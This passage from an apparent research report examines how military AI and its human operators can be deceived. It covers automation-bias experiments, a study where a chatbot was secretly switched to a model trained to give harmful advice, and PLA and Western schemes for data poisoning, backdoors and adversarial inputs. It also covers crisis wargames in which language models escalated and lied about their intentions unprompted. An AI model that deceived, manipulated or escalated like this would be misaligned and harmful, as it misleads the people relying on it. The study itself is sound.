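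People changed their first answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to see its limits.

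The curve shows who changes an answer, not who makes a mistake. Taking advice was often sensible, because half of it was right and people got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft, but they did not test such personnel.

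People changed their answers more often for the human adviser than for the AI when the adviser had been through extensive testing and training, but the reverse was true when the adviser was still in training. An attacker who can imitate a respected analyst might therefore do as well as one who corrupts the software.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. For only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent.

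Training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were better at the task before they received any advice, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. The difference in how the groups responded to advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the cadets had also chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the civilians.

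The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Deferring more to a well-tested adviser is sensible in peacetime, but in war it would help an attacker who has found a weakness the tests missed, because the system's good record would make the crew more willing to accept its errors.

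### When the person cannot look again

Wrong advice did much more damage in a simulated drone mission. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the person had to recall which symbol it had carried. Next, a humanoid robot gave its own answer, which contradicted the person's half the time, at random. The person answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

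People's first answers were right 72 per cent of the time. When the robot contradicted them, they reversed 58 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. It would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, so they kept some ability to tell good advice from bad. Those who reversed were no more confident in the new answer than in the old one, which suggests that they deferred to the robot without being convinced.

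The difference in design probably explains part of the gap between this result and the cadets'. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could match the picture against a guide, while in the drone mission they had only their memory of a symbol shown for about two-thirds of a second. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to check. An officer who sees only the word "fighter" beside a dot is in a situation closer to the drone mission, while one who can also see the radar track and a camera picture is in a situation closer to the aircraft test.

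### Advice designed to mislead

In those experiments the wrong advice arrived at random. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real attack in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They asked 15 people with no professional knowledge of computer security to set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks, but for the last two the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice.

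Eight people followed all of the harmful advice and four followed some of it. People were most likely to accept bad advice when the reason for it fitted what they already believed. Several accepted the advice to run more than one antivirus program at once, because one might catch what another missed. Most rejected the advice to turn off the automatic screen lock, which contradicted something they knew well. But one participant who had never configured a firewall followed the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness".

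Fifteen people are too few to give a reliable rate, and they had no internet access to check the advice. More importantly, none of them reported suspecting deception. Those who noticed bad advice treated it as an ordinary mistake and often still called the chatbot helpful. A crew that thinks the same way would correct one false label and keep using a system that an enemy controls.

Fluent explanations can make wrong answers almost as convincing as right ones. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had 205 people rate, from 1 to 7, their trust in an AI system's answers to exam-style questions. Each answer came with an explanation, and 30 of the 40 answers were wrong. In about 65 per cent of cases, people said they had judged by the explanation, and in those cases their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. People who relied on their own knowledge distinguished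 between them better, giving wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76.

The most persuasive explanations resembled ordinary expert writing, so an officer can't rely on an odd tone as a warning. The setting favoured the attacker, though, because the researchers discarded the least convincing explanations before the study began. They measured trust but did not ask anyone to act on an answer, so the scores do not measure how many decisions would have changed.

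An attacker may not need much skill in psychology to manipulate people through an AI agent. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed purchases and personal conflicts with an AI agent. Agents with a hidden aim swayed people's decisions, and an agent given only the aim could be as effective as one also given established psychological tactics. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), which used a more adversarial design, a malicious AI assistant reduced the performance of human-machine teams, but the researchers thought that its limitations would make the attack largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

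As with an explanation, the person reading a confidence score usually can't check it. Lit and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy influenced people's trust, but much less once they had seen its actual accuracy. An officer can learn a program's actual accuracy only if someone later establishes what each track was, which may take weeks in wartime. A deceived program also calculates its score from the deceptive input, so the score can be high when the program is wrong, as KataGo's was in games that it went on to lose.

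### Experts, time pressure and rare errors

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

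A patient attacker would follow the same order, tampering with a system's advice only after its users trusted it. The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals or missile batteries, because the product was simulated and almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who examined samples with AI advice, found that wrong suggestions did more harm under time pressure. The pathologists also tended to keep their first opinion when the AI contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right, so wrong advice may be most dangerous to experts who have not yet formed an opinion. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often on the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and a more obscured picture, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

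Rare errors are the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The students in Skitka's experiment faced 12 failures in 67 minutes and still missed or accepted about half of them. But if an attacker planted one false label among 10,000 tracks and an officer reviewed 200 tracks a day, the officer would see a false label about once in 50 days of work, after thousands of correct ones. Researchers would need months of testing to get even a few observations from each officer.

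### Volunteers and commanders

Students usually take part for course credit or a small payment, and the West Point cadets earned a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course points. A battery commander's mistake could kill the passengers of an airliner or the people the battery protects. Higher stakes might make a commander check more carefully, or might add stress that encourages deference to the machine. Experiments with volunteers can't show which effect is stronger. Imagined deaths did influence Holbrook's participants, who reversed their answers less readily after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies.

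A commander's organisation can also encourage overreliance on machines. Kahn and colleagues point out that personnel can appear to show automation bias when they are simply following standing orders to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003 partly to an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice in conditions closer to a working relationship. Sixty-two US military cadets spent three months in a command simulation with either a human or a robot adviser. They then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48 per cent of the cadets changed their answers, and the rate was almost the same for human and robot advisers. Of the 30 who changed,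 28 changed again when they received the opposite advice.

Nobody in that experiment was deceived, because the dilemma had no correct answer. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. Still, the second round of changes suggests that the most recent advice can strongly influence decisions, which would help an attacker who can choose when a message arrives.

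Research on false information in general has a similar gap. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of it measures whether people can tell true statements from false ones, with no real consequences, and that much less measures what people do next.

The experiments may also make a reviewer's job look easier than it would be under attack. Skitka's gauges were always right, and the aircraft pictures were genuine. A capable opponent would try to falsify whatever the reviewer might use to check the recommendation.

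### Attacks on trust

People can also rely on a machine too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, which reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, gives an attacker another goal, which is to make the crew distrust the machine. Unlike a semantic attack, an attack on trust works only if the crew notices the machine's errors.

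False alarms are an obvious way to undermine trust in a system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports, in its summary of research on automation, that they often lead people to stop using a system. Suppose that a battery normally receives two genuine alerts and two false ones a week. If an opponent sends cheap drones that set off 36 more false alerts in a week, the share of alerts that are genuine falls from half to one in 20. It is then reasonable for the crew to begin discounting alerts, and once it does, the opponent can send a real missile. The opponent needs to know only what sets off the alarm, which is much easier to learn than how to make a missile look like an airliner.

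People who abandon a useful aid perform worse even if no missile attack follows. In Skitka's experiment, students without the aid gave 11 fewer correct responses to the 88 ordinary events. Rejecting correct output can also be fatal. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting, under extreme stress, the ship's combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

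It is harder to say how common such distrust is. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

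Lost trust may also return. Fan and colleagues found that people's trust declined gradually as they noticed wrong answers, and recovered after a run of correct ones. An attacker might therefore have to keep causing visible errors or strike before trust recovers. The participants were answering exam questions, though, and a crew that has nearly fired on an airliner may take much longer to trust its software again.

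### Remedies for reviewers

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested one-person and two-person crews and found that teaching them about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense because seeing a recommendation can remind trained people to check it, but they get no such reminder when an alert is missing. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone on either kind of error, so a second officer watching the same screen may add little protection.

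Finding a machine's omissions requires someone to examine what it has not flagged, but spot checks work poorly against rare attacks. If an officer inspects a random 5 per cent of the unflagged tracks, a single hidden missile has a 95 per cent chance of escaping inspection.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice can reduce over-reliance. Holbrook's participants decided first but still reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. A first judgement probably helps most when the person can return to the evidence behind it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several ways of making people think before they accepted AI-written drafts. People judged drafts with planted errors less accurately than sound ones, and many of the differences between the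 methods were not statistically significant.

Adding more text from the machine does not reliably help either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to AI predictions about people's incomes and reoffending did not significantly change accuracy or over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the whole task, but can increase it in other conditions. An explanation that points the officer to a particular radar echo is easier to check than a paragraph about the aircraft's probable intentions.

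A sense of personal responsibility may help, but commanders can't create it just by giving an order. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from telling pilots they would have to account for their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Independent sources offer the best chance of exposing a deception, provided that people use them. Skitka's students had accurate gauges but still followed most of the wrong prompts. The battery could require the officer to identify an aircraft from a separate camera before the software shows its recommendation. If the recommendation then contradicted the officer's identification, the officer would have a specific reason to look again. The camera picture would have to bypass the fusion software, or one false input could corrupt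 both the picture and the recommendation.

The order matters because false information can keep influencing people's judgements after it has been corrected, as Allred and colleagues note. Checking the camera before the recommendation appears avoids having to undo that influence later, but it takes time. If the missile is 90 seconds away, a 20-second check uses more than a fifth of the time the crew has left.

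## Military plans, exercises and wargames

For an officer to check a camera before reading the software's recommendation, armed forces have to write, teach and rehearse that procedure. They have begun to train their people for faulty machine advice and to plan how to mislead an enemy's machines. Published plans and exercises show what they intend and have practised, but only a war, or a test against someone else's system with an independent count of the errors, could prove that a method works.

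### Data, algorithms and computing power

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have a scheme for defeating an enemy's AI by attacking its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* traces the scheme to an article in PLA Daily, the force's newspaper, which argued that this is the most reliable method. Chinese writers stress the same three things when they describe their own use of AI in war, according to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*.

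In one attack on data, soldiers disguise a truck as a different vehicle, using coatings and emitters that reproduce the other vehicle's radar echo, heat, appearance and engine vibration. Copying several signals at once could defeat a system that compares readings from its sensors. The scheme also includes junk data and corrupted examples.

Attacks on algorithms exploit a model's weak spots with crafted inputs and logical tricks. One version interferes with the "reward", the score that some programs learn to maximise, to make them waste time on fruitless searches. A classifier no longer receives rewards once its training has finished, so this version would work only on a system that is still learning or that scores possible plans as it goes. Such scores can be badly wrong, as KataGo's estimates were in the Go games it lost, but KataGo's attackers had a copy of the program to practise on.

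Attacks on computing power range from missiles and cyberattacks on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up the enemy's processors. If the coastal battery's computer can assess 1,000 radar contacts a minute and noise raises the number arriving to 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a minute. After four minutes, a new contact has to wait two minutes, so a missile 90 seconds away would arrive before the computer had assessed it. Noticing the delay would not shorten it, but the crew probably would notice, so this is disruption and not a semantic attack.

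Much of the scheme draws on methods civilian researchers have already published. A 2024 study by PLA researchers, which Defense One summarises, lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks, all of which have worked in laboratories under favourable conditions. The list shows that the PLA follows this research, but not that it can apply the methods to an American or Taiwanese system it has never examined.

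The three-part scheme has no separate category for the officer who reads the machine's output. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that PLA theorists cover people under cognitive domain operations, which aim to shape an opponent's perceptions and decisions. An attacker who targeted machines and people separately could miss the best opportunities, because a false label does the most harm when it reaches an officer who already expects it.

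### Stoves and bombing raids

In *Beware of "data risks" in operational planning*, PLA Daily contributors Xu and Shi (2021) predicted that deception through data would spread from people to machines, and warned that headquarters could fall into "data traps" laid by an enemy. They also recommended creating bad data to hide one's own intentions.

One of their examples is the preparation for the Normandy landings, when the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and dropped two tonnes of bombs around Calais for every tonne on Normandy. Another is from the fourth century BC, when the Chinese strategist Sun Bin had his army light 100,000 cooking stoves on its first day in enemy territory, 50,000 on the second and 30,000 on the third. The rival commander, Pang Juan, concluded that more than half the soldiers had deserted, and walked into an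 ambush.

Pang Juan counted the stoves correctly but wrongly assumed that fewer stoves meant fewer soldiers. That rule had presumably held for armies that were not trying to deceive anyone. A program trained on such armies could learn the same rule and make the same error. Xu and Shi proposed collecting other kinds of evidence, such as equipment, food supplies, horses and footprints.

Such PLA Daily articles are some evidence of the PLA's intentions, because the newspaper's editors check that its contents agree with military and party positions, according to the translator's note to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. But the articles are not orders, and as of 2024 the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for AI-based warfare, as Bresnick (2024) noted in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*.

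### Training officers to overrule the machine

Defense One describes a PLA Daily article which warned that PLA commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. The proposed remedy is for instructors to add deception to simulations and run wargames with people and machines together, so that officers learn to recognise bad advice and override it. Later commentary suggested that instructors record when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why.

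Practice against planted errors goes further than the briefings that Skitka and colleagues tested, which did not reduce errors of omission. Officers get feedback on each planted error, including a missile missing from the machine's list. Trainers would also have to count how often officers reject correct advice, because an exercise that rewards only overrides would teach them to distrust all the machine's advice. The exercises would need long stretches in which the machine is right, because real deceptions may be rare.

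The same commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between operator and tool. If this means that officers should understand how a program produces its advice, it should help them spot errors. But if it means that officers and programs should assess situations in the same way, it would weaken the independent check that the training is supposed to provide.

The effort also reaches ordinary personnel. The Chinese navy's newspaper ran a series for them that included Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That year, Lieutenant General He Lei urged tight limits on AI in war and said that people must keep authority over life and death. None of this shows how well officers perform after training. To show that, the PLA would have to publish error counts like those Kahn and colleagues collected from West Point cadets.

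### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

The most detailed account of a rehearsal describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. In Chinese exercises, Red represents the PLA and Blue its enemy, the reverse of the usual Western practice (Logan 2017, *The Evolution of the PLA's Red-Blue Exercises*). According to Defense One, Blue used AI-assisted targeting to attack Red's artillery at night and appeared to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, exercise control called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

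The Red commander then explained that Red had spread decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and targeting software identified these as real. When Blue fired at the decoys, it revealed where its own guns were.

Decoys can both waste an enemy's ammunition and expose its guns, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Red has 12 real gun positions and 36 decoys, and Blue can strike 24 positions. If Blue can't tell them apart, it hits six real ones on average (24 × 12/48). If its software recognises half of the decoys, 30 candidates remain and Blue hits nine or ten real ones (24 × 12/30). Better recognition wastes fewer shots on decoys, but Blue still fires 24 times, and a radar that traces shells back to their source can locate its guns whether or not the targets are real.

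The exercise is weak evidence about AI. The explanation comes from the winning commander, who had an incentive to credit the plan rather than other causes, such as slow movement by Blue's crews. Blue's software and its officers could both have spotted the decoys, and the account does not separate their mistakes. To learn whether the software made matters worse, the organisers would have had to repeat the attack with human analysts choosing targets from the same sensor data. They would also have needed a run without decoys, since Blue might have lost many of its guns anyway.

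Decoys seem to be a regular part of PLA training. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills, so pilots had to tell them apart. Chinese air-defence studies treat very low-altitude attack as a contest between decoys, deceptive signatures and AI-aided recognition. A 2024 study describes a method for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. The defensive side of this work may prove more useful, because the PLA can test its own sensors as often as it likes.

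### What the Chinese military asks companies to build

Procurement requests are better evidence of intention than articles because they are usually funded. Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They focused on requests for command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

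Several requests concerned seeing through deception. One was for improving the "de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel", and others were for helping missiles tell targets from background clutter. Many were for software that combines data from different kinds of sensor. A request for detecting deepfakes (convincing synthetic images, video or audio of people) called for four detection models and three sets of test data.

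Other requests would help the PLA to deceive or disrupt. One described an "intelligent deepfake system" that could replace faces and generate scenes with sound, and that had a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. The PLA also asked for tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications. It requested an active cyber defence platform with network deception and honeypots, which are sham computers that lure intruders so that defenders can watch them.

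The requests for decision support systems may matter most to anyone planning to deceive the PLA. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees such systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Some would collect news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension, and help commanders plan their response to major events. Because these systems would depend on material that outsiders can publish, they could be vulnerable to fabricated articles like those Zhang and Stadie tested, though the PLA may check its sources more carefully.

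The requests show what the PLA wanted, not what it received. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They had no access to classified documents and did not try to count requests by type. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading.

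Chinese companies already advertise products that would fit the counter-AI scheme. Defense One mentions inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts from JX Gauss and equipment from Chengdu M&S Electronics that generates false target signals. The advertisements do not establish that these decoys fool modern sensors. RealAI sells software that automatically builds inputs to fool a client's model. The software is meant for defence, but a military customer could also use it to practise attacks on a copied model.

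### Chinese doubts about Chinese systems

Chinese specialists writing in their own journals are less confident about military AI than the counter-AI scheme might suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, of which 59 discussed obstacles to using it. Twenty of the 59 came from people affiliated with the PLA and 16 from the defence industry. The specialists worried about the attacks in the scheme, writing that enemies could contaminate training data, deceive neural networks with altered inputs, and fool China's optical sensors with false targets and camouflage.

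China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so its models have to learn largely from exercises and simulations, which may not resemble the next war. Real combat would not necessarily solve this because, as several of the specialists pointed out, deception makes battlefield data hard to label. At Zhurihe, the organisers could say afterwards which guns were decoys. In a war, an undiscovered decoy may be recorded as a real gun, and the next version of the classifier will be trained on that error. One successful deception could therefore make later ones more likely to succeed.

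Large collections of data also give an attacker more to tamper with. Some of the specialists feared that commanders would never know whether an enemy had already entered their networks. This uncertainty could make commanders distrust accurate systems, which would benefit an enemy even if it had never entered the networks.

These articles do not measure the PLA's actual weaknesses. Some of the writers had no access to secret programmes, and Bresnick warns that censorship may have removed more critical views. Part of the criticism is also out of date, such as the complaint that AI struggles to reason on its own. The concern about poisoned data still applies, since larger models have not solved that problem.

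The PLA still wants AI despite these doubts. PLA Daily (2020) carried a warning that algorithms built on large amounts of data are fragile when the data are poisoned, and that countries might adopt unreliable systems anyway because none would risk falling behind. Six years later, the newspaper urged the PLA to move faster on AI, citing its use in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran (Liu, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*).

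### Data as a target

Interest in corrupting an opponent's data extends beyond China. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, November 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy. The United States already uses a decision support system, the Maven Smart System, for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and China, Russia and Israel are adopting such systems too. As commanders rely more on these systems, an opponent gains more by altering the systems' input data.

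Bresnick and Probasco also warned of consequences for civilian uses of data. One reason, according to the Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War*, is that civilian and military organisations reuse and share the same datasets. Poisoned data can therefore spread into infrastructure or humanitarian work, whereas poisoned fuel for an armoured vehicle harms few civilians. Ship positions are a plausible example. Several PLA requests sought to learn normal traffic patterns from the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their location, course and speed. Someone who falsified those broadcasts to mislead the PLA would also mislead merchant crews who use them to avoid collisions.

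Some Western writers want their governments to use such methods. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues for covert US operations to poison the training data of adversaries' AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* recommends planting false indicators in public sources that Chinese models read. Zhang Zhiwei's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* urges Taiwan's navy to develop data pollution and decoys against Chinese AI wargaming systems, which may be able to infer where hidden forces are from incomplete information. These are proposals by individual writers and do not show that any government has adopted the idea.

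The proposal to plant false indicators has a drawback in a crisis. Probasco and colleagues warn that China's growing reliance on AI to interpret world events could complicate signalling and the control of escalation. If Washington had spent years training Chinese models to treat certain naval movements as insignificant, and then used one of those movements to show that it was serious, the models would underrate the warning. Corrupted data could also make a harmless movement look like preparation for war, and the planners who corrupted it could not be sure which error would result. The false indicators might also mislead journalists and allied analysts who read the same sources.

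The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds that the PLA may already be corrupting its own data. If subordinates report what their leaders want to hear and planners train models on those reports, the models will overestimate Chinese strength. An outside attacker could add little to these errors and would struggle to tell which ones it had caused.

### Warnings from US commanders and allies

US officials have lately spoken more about defence. In August 2026 they warned that the information environment is "much less transparent" than before and that AI will make it worse (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). InternetUA's summary of Tucker's report attributes the main warning to Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations. Bradley said that AI-generated hoaxes had reached his own staff. He sees the next challenge as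 protecting databases and intelligence systems from hostile AI agents that could alter information from inside without anyone noticing.

The hoaxes show that people have tried to use AI to deceive a US headquarters, but not that any decision changed as a result. The claim about hostile agents inside military databases is a forecast. Bradley also credited AI models with helping to rescue the pilot of a downed F-15 in April, so the warning came from a commander who relies on these systems and expects to keep using them.

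NATO's public position is mainly defensive. Its 2021 AI strategy committed members to protect their systems from interference, manipulation and sabotage. Also in 2021, Zhao Xiangang, a Chinese officer and PLA Daily contributor, described how Russia had studied the US military's reliance on networks and developed a theory of "network-breaking warfare" in response. His account is an outside interpretation of Russian ideas. The theory combines attacks on key nodes, jamming of communications and navigation, and cyberattacks, most of which would stop a decision chain rather than mislead it. The Russian concept of reflexive control covers deception, but Zhao does not connect it to network-breaking warfare.

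A small-scale deception clearly worked against people in the war in Ukraine. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a false radio call from a Ukrainian command post in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench when it was unclear which side held it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out to search the trench. The Russians had evidently been listening, and their reaction revealed who held it. Maurin, who now runs a company that makes decoys, argues that armies should aim such deceptions at the whole automated chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions, but states that the effect on classifiers is a proposal and was not observed at the trench.

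### The RAND game

Wargames can test decisions that no army can rehearse in the field, such as whether to start a war. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They varied the extent to which people or machines made each side's decisions. They also distinguished between crewed and uncrewed forces, because killing a crew sends a different message from sinking an empty vessel.

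Players gave their systems more autonomy to signal that they would not back down. The speed of these systems then led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a related finding by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. Both results give a government a reason to remove people from the chain, or to pretend that it has. If the coastal battery's commander announces a switch to automatic, an enemy may hesitate to fly near it. But if the enemy believes the announcement, it also learns that no officer will question a false label.

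The RAND game was exploratory, and one game cannot show how often machines would cause a war. It varied who made the decisions but did not test the effects of false information. Its result on speed still applies to deception, because an attacker who triggers one automatic response may not need to deceive anyone again if the other side's machines respond in turn.

### Language models in crisis games

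Researchers can use language models to run the same simulated crisis many times. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes simulations in which models made decisions for eight fictional nations over 14 days. In each run, one model controlled all eight nations and a separate model described the consequences of their actions. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

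All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated in some runs, often in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues also worried about models that only advise. Officers facing more information than they can absorb might carry out a model's proposals "with minimal deliberation", so that in practice the model would make the decisions.

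Every nation in a run used the same model, so the game may have exaggerated or hidden some dangers. Eight copies of one model share the same tendencies, so if the model responds to an arms buildup with its own, each buildup would prompt more. Real governments would have human ministers and use different models and data. The game also used models from 2023, which are several generations behind current ones.

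In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' on strategy but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. In the discussions the models simulated, the players agreed with one another too readily. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' decisions.

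Reflexive control depends on the particular opponent's filter. If a model gives nearly the same decision for a pacifist and a sociopath, as in that last result, planners rehearsing a deception cannot use it to predict which of the two would be fooled. Newer models may imitate individuals better, but planners would need to test them against real people before trusting the rehearsal.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced a move and separately chose its actual move, so it could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose to give way, although some reduced the level of violence, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

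The models in Payne's study lied about their intentions without being instructed to, and they reasoned about what the opponent believed. Of these studies, Payne's comes closest to testing the effects of false information, because each model had to decide how far to trust statements that might be false. In 86 per cent of the games, accidents made an action more severe than the model had intended, and the opponent had to respond to the unintended action.

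A bluff, though, differs from an attack on the decision chain in where the false information comes from. Payne's models faced a known rival with a reason to lie, and could compare its words with its earlier actions. A planted intelligence report would come from a source the model had reason to treat as reliable. None of the four games gave some teams a false report and others a true one, so they cannot show how much deception would change a decision about war.

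Researchers could easily add such a test by rerunning one of these crises and inserting a single false report in half of the games, for example that an enemy submarine has left port. They could give human teams the same report, then count how many decisions changed and how many teams asked for confirmation, and check whether an adviser model made its human team more or less likely to ask.

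## False news and false orders in automated markets

In April 2013 hackers exposed the US stock market to a false report, roughly the test that the crisis games lacked. Markets are the best-recorded decision chains in which machines act on other machines' output. Exchanges record orders and trades to the millisecond or finer, so researchers can follow a disturbance from one program to the next. But researchers cannot rerun the day without the false report, and public price data do not show whether a program or a person made a trade.

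### The false Associated Press post

At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press (AP) account on Twitter falsely reported that there had been two explosions in the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. Between 1:08 and 1:10, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 1.0 per cent, from 14,697.15 to 14,548.58 (Silverstein, 2013, *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking, False Tweet Led to Temporary*). The post stayed up for about four minutes. The index was roughly back to normal by 1:13 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Syrian Electronic Army hacks AP; DOW briefly tumbles*), and by 1:45 it was more than 120 points above the previous day's close (WYSU, 2013).

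Many accounts say the post wiped out $136.5 billion, a figure that KQED attributes to a Reuters estimate for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gives $121 billion. Both figures come from multiplying a brief fall in price by all the shares in existence, most of which nobody sold. Only people who sold during the dip lost money, and those who bought from them gained what they lost.

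The post probably affected prices in several ways. Some firms buy access to social media and search it for news that traders can use. BuzzFeed News' *How Your Tweets Could Crash The Global Economy* reports that one of them, Dataminr, played a role in both the fall and the recovery. An alert from such a service can go to a person or straight into a trading program. Once prices start to fall, other programs may sell in response to the fall, without processing the post.

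Nobody has established how much of the selling came from programs. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* reported that some traders blamed automatic trading at the time. But Karppi and Crawford (2015), in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, concluded that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms made it difficult to show cause and effect. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because the fall took two or three minutes and people could have joined in. A true report is better evidence of machine reading. In April 2015 the analytics firm Selerity posted Twitter's earnings before their official release, and Twitter's shares plunged six seconds later. Karppi (2015), in *Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms*, cites analysts who thought high-frequency traders had used the post.

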